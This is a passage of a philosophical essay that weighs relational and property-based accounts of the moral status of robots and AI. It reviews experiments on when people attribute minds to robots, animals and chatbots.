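This is partly right. Gellers still doesn't need to know what a robot is like inside, because he relies on how it appears. He also doesn't have to choose one morally important property for everybody, but only because he leaves the choice to whoever is present. However, he can't keep his promise that an entity need not resemble us in order to count. He admits that people favour some forms and attributes over others, and that this might put less human-like entities at a disadvantage. It would be much harder for a robot arm in a car factory to count than for Paro.

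### Danaher on behaviour as evidence

John Danaher's ethical behaviourism can look like another form of relationalism. In a 2020 paper, Danaher argued that if a robot consistently behaves like a being we already accept as having moral status, this is enough reason to give the robot the same status. A robot that did everything a dog does would have a dog's moral status, without anyone needing to look inside it first. Beyer's 2024 bachelor's thesis, *Reframing the Moral Status Question*, counts Danaher among the proponents of the "relational turn", along with Coeckelbergh and Gunkel.

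But Danaher treats behaviour as *evidence*. He can accept that a dog matters because it is sentient, and add that we have no better evidence of its sentience than its behaviour. His view then gives a rule for when to accept the first premise of Coeckelbergh's three-line argument, that *x* has property *p*. Even if behaviour grounded our duties, as it does in Sætra's description of the view, the view would still be a properties theory, because perfect duplicates tend to behave alike.

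Two cases show how this view differs from relationalism. Paro doesn't feed, grow, or try to escape from danger as a live baby seal does, so it probably fails Danaher's test, and its five years with the resident don't change that. A robot that behaves exactly like a dog passes the test, even if it lives in an empty warehouse where only a security camera has ever recorded it and nobody has any relationship with it. *Social Robots and Society* distinguishes the question of whether robots can have, imitate or represent morally relevant properties from the question of how people relate to them. Danaher's view answers the first question.

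Danaher's standard of evidence is open to dispute. When an actor screams on stage, the audience stays seated because it knows she is acting. Danaher can reply that her behaviour over the whole evening shows this, since she gets up and takes a bow. But an engineer who has programmed a robot to whimper when a sensor is pressed also knows why it whimpers, and it is hard to see why she should ignore this. If behaviour is sufficient but not necessary evidence, Danaher can accept other evidence about beings that can't show what they feel, such as the newborns whom doctors paralysed for surgery.

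### Two ways of deliberating

*The Moral Status of Social Robots* (2024) describes the dispute between individualists and relationalists as an impasse. It proposes a pragmatic approach in which we use the two views as methods of deliberation that suit different occasions, instead of treating them as rival theories about what gives a thing moral status.

Individualism suits occasions when people with different outlooks have to agree on a rule. The members of a research ethics committee may never agree on why mice matter, but they can probably agree that mice feel pain, and then write rules to limit that pain. Relationalism suits people who want to examine or change their outlook. Surgeons who work with increasingly capable robots might wonder whether a robot could be a fellow surgeon. The author thinks imagination and films such as *Her* would help them more than a list of properties.

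Relationalists must accept that properties can feature in good moral reasons. "Because she can feel pain" seems a good answer to someone who asks why he shouldn't pull a cat's tail, and relationalists haven't explained why so many people find it convincing. Individualists, in turn, must stop claiming that properties give *everyone* a reason. Whether a cat's pain gives someone a reason depends on their "practical identity", a term the author takes from Christine Korsgaard for the roles and commitments in which a person finds value.

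Individualists give up a lot with this concession, because moral status was supposed to give reasons to every moral agent. Suppose the farmhand who kicks Doris's sister has no commitments that make a pig's pain matter to him. The farmer can still forbid him to kick pigs, but on this view the farmhand has not overlooked any reason of his own. The committee has a related problem, because it looks for properties that matter to the people involved, and the mice are not among them.

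The author also reads Coeckelbergh's relationalism as a method rather than a claim that relations ground moral status. This fits Coeckelbergh's refusal to simply replace properties with relations. If this reading is correct, the residual-properties objection doesn't apply to him, since he has no theory of grounds that could tacitly rely on properties. But then he also offers no alternative to the properties approach, since Singer could use the same method to study why people ignore the suffering of pigs.

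Mosakas raises a problem for relationalists who do make a claim about the grounds of moral status. Their view seems to imply that Robinson Crusoe lacks moral status because he is alone, while the robot seal Paro has it. Mosakas replies on their behalf that anyone who had to choose between saving Crusoe and saving Paro would thereby enter into a relation with Crusoe. But this reply would also give moral status to Crusoe's table, since someone might have to choose between saving the table and saving Paro.

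### Irreplaceable robots

Liu and Wang, who propose relational continuity as the main standard, would judge a social robot by whether it has become irreplaceable in a network of social relations. They assess this by how embedded it is in people's interactions, how much people depend on what it does, and how strong the emotional connection is.

The companion seal does well on all three criteria if the resident talks to it every morning, can't settle without it, and loves it, while the ordinary toaster does well on the first two at most. These criteria are a better standard than the length of a relationship alone, but a child's security blanket may also meet them, because she takes it everywhere, can't sleep without it, and loves it.

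"Irreplaceable" can also mean two things. Suppose a nurse secretly swaps the companion seal for a perfect copy, and the resident never notices. If a thing is irreplaceable only when nothing else could do the same for her, the original seal was replaceable. If it is irreplaceable because nothing else has its history, so is Lincoln's pen, which nobody can wrong. The farmer could also easily replace Doris's sister. Liu and Wang propose their standard for robots, so they don't have to apply it to pigs, but they would then need to explain why being irreplaceable matters so much more for a machine than for an animal.

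### Four ways of combining them

Properties and relations can work together in at least four ways. Two cases show how these differ: the companion seal, which probably feels nothing, and the cat trapped on the far side of the castaway's island, which has no ties to any human being.

| How the theory combines them | Companion seal | Trapped cat |
|---|---|---|
| A property is the threshold, and relations add duties | No moral status | Moral status, but perhaps no right to be rescued |
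| Observable properties are evidence of moral status | Probably no moral status | Moral status |
| Either is enough alone | Moral status, if companionship is the right kind of relation | Moral status |
| Both count, and we weigh them together | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

Palmer's view of animals is a threshold theory. Its answers are probably the ones most people would give, and it can explain why someone might owe the cat a rescue after all, for instance if sailors had abandoned its ancestors on the island. But it doesn't help a relationalist who wants to include the seal.

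If observable properties are only evidence, relations matter mainly because they let people observe those properties. A nurse who has charged the seal every night for five years knows a lot about it, and most of what she knows suggests that it has no experiences. Nobody has observed the cat, but anyone who reached it would soon have evidence that it was suffering.

A relationalist concedes least by saying that a being's properties or its relations can each be enough alone for moral status. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's "psycho-social view", in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), is a possible example. They hold that only psychological and social properties affect moral status, not the kind of body a being has. This leaves room for something without experience to qualify through its social properties. If either is enough, the cat qualifies through its suffering.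 But this doesn't support the claim about the seal, which still faces the earlier objections about the volleyball and about things that have no welfare.

When a theory weighs properties and relations together, the result depends on how it combines them. Suppose we score an entity's experience, *p*, and its relations with us, *r*, from 0 to 1. The cat has *p* = 1 and *r* = 0, and the seal has *p* = 0 and *r* = 1. If moral status is *p* × *r*, both get 0, and the cat has no moral status because nobody has met it. If it is *p* + *r*, both get 1, and a much-loved machine matters as much as an animal in agony. We could give experience more weight, say 10*p* + *r*, but we would have to justify the 10. Warren avoids some of these problems by ranking her principles instead of adding up scores. Gellers lets the weights depend on the encounter, so there are no weights for the cat until somebody finds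 it.

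## What experiments show about which comes first

Experiments can show what leads people to think that a resident's love for her seal or a cat's pain matters, although they can't show how to weigh one against the other. Both sides of the dispute have made claims about how people come to think so. Sætra says that how we relate to an entity depends on its properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that we "always and already decide" who counts, and only afterwards find the properties that seem to justify our decision.

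Psychologists can test both claims. If Sætra is right, changing only a robot's features should change how much people care about it. If Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are right, changing only how somebody treats the robot should change which features people find in it. Psychologists have found both effects, though they differ greatly in size.

### A scalpel in the sensors

The best-known evidence for Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's order is *The Harm-Made Mind*, a 2013 paper by the psychologists Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner. In four experiments, people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state when somebody harmed it on purpose. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* describes one story, in which a nurse intentionally unplugs a vegetative patient's food supply. People who read this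 attributed more mind to the patient than people who read that the nurse did her job. The researchers concluded that morality creates minds and not the other way round. A fifth experiment complicated this conclusion, because people attributed less mind to victims who were conscious to begin with when those victims were harmed.

In these experiments, some participants read that Dr Richardson, the caretaker of a robot called George, often stabs a scalpel into George's sensors because he envies George's creator. Others read that he often oils George's circuits. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two more runs of this experiment, with 429 and 677 people. The original George could detect and show emotions such as fear, and the researchers added a version that couldn't.

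Stabbing George made people slightly more willing to say that he could feel pain. In the second experiment, the average rating for the emotional George was 2.73 with the scalpel and 2.14 without it, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). People who read about the stabbing still mostly disagreed that George could feel pain, though less strongly than those who didn't.

*Partial eta squared*, a common measure of effect size in psychology, is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains once we set the other factors aside. The stabbing explained about 1% of the variation in the first experiment and 2% in the second, while George's emotional abilities explained 8% and 14%. The smallest effect in the 2013 experiments was equivalent to about 3.5%, so the effect of harm seems to be real but smaller than it first appeared.

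Wieringa and colleagues also did not find that the stabbing raised ratings of George's mind as a whole. It seemed to have two opposing effects on those ratings. People who thought George could feel pain also thought he had more of a mind, but apart from this, the stabbing slightly lowered the ratings. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that people first react to George as a victim and then play down his mind to make the harm seem less bad.

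A story about harm might also raise ratings of pain for a simpler reason. In the second experiment, Dr Richardson created George, and the story makes clear that he knows his actions harm George. A reader could reasonably take this as evidence that George can be harmed, since the person who built a robot ought to know whether anything can harm it. She would then be drawing a conclusion from the story rather than inventing a property to fit a moral judgement she had already made.

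Another result from the same experiments helps relationalists more. People thought it was wrong to stab George, and there was no good evidence that they thought it more wrong when he could detect and show emotions. They condemned the stabbing without first deciding that George could feel it. However, they may have been condemning Dr Richardson's character. Readers of the stabbing story rated him as much less kind and helpful in general. This effect explained 36% of the variation in one experiment and 22% in the other, far more than any effect on ratings of George's mind. Someone who thinks that only a cruel man would stab a robot has a Kantian reason to object, which doesn't require George to have any moral status.

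### Burns, tasers and flowers

Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, used pictures instead of stories because stories direct readers' attention to particular details. Each of 253 participants saw one computer-generated face, either human or robotic, with the same neutral expression. Half the faces had a burn on one side. In every picture somebody held out either a taser or a flower.

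People attributed more mind to the burned faces, whether human or robotic. The burn explained 3% of the variation in ratings, and whether the face looked human explained 37%. On a seven-point scale, the human faces averaged about 4.5 for mind and the robotic ones about 2.2. Whether the face was about to receive an electric shock or a flower made no detectable difference to these ratings.

This makes the study hard to cite in support of relationalism. The taser and the flower represent how somebody is treating the robot, and they had no clear effect. The burn had a clear effect, but it is a visible feature of the robot's face. Küster and Swiderska point out that any kind or cruel treatment may be enough to make people see a mind in the recipient. Their study couldn't test this because it had no picture of a robot being left alone.

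Other work suggests that kindness can have this effect. According to Küster and Swiderska, a 2017 experiment, *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, found that people attributed more mind to a robot if they imagined actively helping it. Helping is closer than the scalpel to what happens in a care home, where the resident strokes her seal and keeps it company. By contrast, *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) reports three experiments on robots that do harm, and concludes that people dehumanize such robots, that is, deny them human mental capacities. If so, people's moral view of a robot can affect how much mind they see in it. Gunkel himself worked with Küster and Swiderska on *I saw it on YouTube!* (2020), a study of how online videos shape people's views of robots' minds and morality.

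### Dried beef and dried nuts

The evidence about animals is better for relationalists because it involves a relation that participants really have, since most of them eat meat. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies that tested whether eating meat affects what people think animals' minds are like.

In the first study, people attributed fewer mental capacities to animals they considered suitable for eating. This result alone can't show which comes first, since people may think less of an animal's mind because they eat it, or may be willing to eat it because they think less of its mind. The second study found that meat eaters denied minds to food animals when the researchers reminded them of the link between meat and animal suffering. In the third, people denied animals' minds more when they expected to eat meat soon. Neither a reminder nor an upcoming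 meal changes what an animal can feel, so the later studies suggest that people adjust their view of an animal's mind to suit how they treat it.

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, gave people either dried beef or dried nuts and then asked them about a cow. Those who ate beef gave the cow a lower moral status and felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general. Eating beef also lowered their ratings of the cow's capacity to suffer, but only indirectly. This fits the order Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe, in which people first decide what an animal is owed and their view of its mind follows from that.

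These findings have held up fairly well. In 2024, *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* repeated the first two of the 2012 studies with large samples and again supported the original hypotheses. It did not repeat the third, in which people expected to eat meat.

So a farming family probably thinks that Doris, the pig by the stove, is brighter than her sister in the fattening shed, partly because they plan to eat the sister. Relationalists are right that this happens. But the psychologists call it *denial*, which implies that the sister has the mind the family fails to acknowledge. They explain it by a conflict people feel between enjoying meat and not wanting to hurt animals with minds. People would have no motive to deny an animal's mind unless they already thought it was a reason not to hurt the animal. The family's behaviour therefore shows that their relation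 to each pig affects which properties they see in it, but it also suggests that they accept something like the properties approach, even though it conflicts with their wish to eat meat.

### Which features make people care

Other experiments change the features and measure the concern. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked 1,163 people to evaluate descriptions of AIs with different combinations of 11 features. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature contributes. Each of the 11 features made people think it more wrong to harm an AI. The largest effects came from having a human-like physical body and from being "prosocial", which covered expressing emotions, recognizing other people's, cooperating and making moral judgements.

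This is good evidence that features affect concern. The AIs existed only as descriptions and the participants had no history with them, so the participants can't have been looking for properties to justify an existing attachment. A relationalist could say that the participants learned what a human-like body or a show of emotion means by living among people. No doubt they did, but everybody grows up with those relations, and the differences in concern between one AI and another still come from the features.

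The results support the properties approach less than they might seem to. Hardly any philosophers think that a human-like body matters in itself, and Schwitzgebel and Garza explicitly rule it out. Most of the prosocial features are abilities to deal with others, so they fit a view like Metz's better than Singer's.

The design also leaves out relationships, which matter most to relationalists. People who are given only a list of features can base their judgments only on those features. A researcher could easily add a line such as "has been a widow's companion for five years" to half the descriptions and measure how much it changed people's answers. If the line made people think it much more wrong to destroy a robot whose other features stayed the same, the survey would show the same contrast as the example of the companion seal and the seal in the cupboard.

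### Stories about Ray

In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (2021), Jaime Banks gave participants much more freedom. After watching a video of a robot called Ray, 442 people in the United States wrote short stories in which somebody treated Ray well or badly. Ray had a human-like body in one version of the video, looked like a six-legged spider in another, and was a stationary one-eyed machine in the third.

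In one story, Ray arrives at a deli in a party of four and the hostess asks whether they mean three. In another, somebody calls Ray a can opener. People also wrote about treating Ray unfairly by voiding its warranty, and about showing loyalty by joining an AI uprising. Banks sorted the stories by theme and didn't measure effect sizes. She interprets them as showing that people imagine treating a robot well by bringing it into human company, and treating it badly by putting it back among mere things. The hostess leaves Ray out of the count without examining its inner states, which is much how Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would describe her.

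However, the instructions were partly responsible for this. They prompted participants to describe, for example, what it would look like for someone to treat Ray with kindness "for its physical mental, or emotional well-being". Anyone who answered had to write as though Ray had a well-being, even if they didn't believe it did. The stories show that people can imagine wronging a robot, but not how many people think a robot can actually be wronged.

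A later analysis of the stories, *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (2025), compared the three bodies. Across 1,395 stories, it found hardly any difference in whether people portrayed Ray as a being that someone could treat morally or immorally. This seems to conflict with the large effect of human-like bodies that Ladak and colleagues found. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since people who have to write about Ray's well-being will do so whatever shape Ray is. Ray also gave the same short speech in the same female voice in all three videos, and the voice and speech may be most of what people respond to, even when Ray looks like a spider.

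### Pricing a machine's pictures

Only one of these studies was designed to test Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's theories directly. In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) asked whether people would think more highly of an AI system after looking at pictures it had made. In the first experiment, 140 people put prices on ten computer-generated images. Half of them rated the system's mind before seeing the images, and half afterwards.

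Seeing the pictures first made no significant difference to how much agency or experience people attributed to the system. The researchers say that pricing pictures may be too weak a form of interaction. The sample was also too small to support a firm conclusion. It was large enough to detect a factor that explained about 6% of the variation, but stabbing George explained only 1% or 2%. People who saw the pictures first rated the system slightly higher for experience, 0.42 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Relative to the spread of the answers, this difference is about as large as the effect of stabbing George, but in a group of this size it could easily be due to chance.

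The second experiment, with 263 people, adapted Coeckelbergh's suggestion that a robot might gain indirect moral standing from people's attachment to it. After pricing each picture, participants saw how highly other people had supposedly valued it. The researchers tripled these figures for some participants, who then raised their own prices but didn't rate the system as more deserving of protection or moral consideration. This is probably weak evidence about attachment, since someone can pay a lot for a painting without feeling anything for the painter.

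The most interesting result went in the other direction. In the first experiment, people who had to think about the system's mind before seeing its pictures valued them at $2,149 on average, while those who saw the pictures first valued them at $3,244. Thinking about what the system lacked seems to have made people less impressed by its work. Lima and colleagues conclude that the properties approach and the relational approach may be "intertwined". That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it. Valuing a picture is different from having moral concern for whatever made it, and the difference in prices did not reappear in the second experiment, perhaps because people could also see other people's prices.

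### From George to chatbots

Most of this research now looks dated. George was a character in a paragraph, and the system that Lima and colleagues used could produce a picture but couldn't answer questions about it. People can now talk to a chatbot every evening for months, so Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, looked well beyond social robots and studied how people perceive mind and morality across a much wider range of AI systems.

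People can feel concern for a chatbot even though it has no fur, face or body, so concern doesn't require a human-like body. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection, and lost his job as a result. Both sides could claim him as an example. A critic of relationalism will say that he noticed what LaMDA could do, inferred that it was sentient, and therefore wanted to protect it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh will say that he came to treat it as somebody by talking to it, and then attributed to it the sentience that his response seemed to require. Lemoine's own account can't settle which came first, because people often don't know what caused their beliefs.

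A better test would follow people over time. A researcher could give identical robot seals to two hundred care home residents and ask them, on the first day and every month for a year, what they think the seal can feel and how wrong it would be to throw it away. The results would support Gunkel and Coeckelbergh if residents became protective first and began to talk about the seal's feelings later, and Sætra if the residents who saw feelings in the seal on the first day were the ones who later became protective. Very likely some residents would follow each pattern, and many would change in both ways at once. The experiments described here can't distinguish these patterns, because they measure people's reactions to a story, a picture or a snack within a single session. The people who wrote about Ray also reported very little experience with social robots.

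### The premises that experiments can test

Sætra's premise that how we relate to an entity depends on its properties is partly an empirical claim. The experiments support the weaker version that he attributes to Gellers, that properties *influence* our relations. They count against the stronger version, that properties *determine* them, since the people who ate beef and the people who ate nuts judged the same cow but disagreed about what they owed it.

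Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's reversed premise, that an entity's properties depend on how we relate to it, is no better supported. The studies of meat eaters support it if "properties" means the ones that people *ascribe*. But even ascribed properties don't always depend on relations, since participants also responded to the features of AIs they had never met. And no study here supports the premise if it is about the properties an entity *has*. Wieringa and colleagues write that their results suggest mind, "and thereby morality", is often in the eyes of the beholder. But they measured people's beliefs about George's pain. Those beliefs varied with the story, which gives us no reason to think that a real robot's pain, if it had any, would vary with them.

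The remaining premises are about what moral status itself depends on. Evidence about how people ascribe moral status can't settle that, because what causes people to ascribe it need not be what grounds it. Singer and Kittay could each keep their view of what grounds moral status whichever order the experiments had found.

Eating beef rather than nuts lowered the moral status that people gave the cow, but presumably nobody thinks the cow came to matter less because someone had eaten beef. Coeckelbergh wouldn't say so either, because he thinks moral status depends on a whole society's language and practices, not on what one person does. But he then needs a reason, other than the number of people involved, to treat a brief change in one person's attitude as a mistake about the cow and a lasting change in everyone's attitude as a change in what we owe it.
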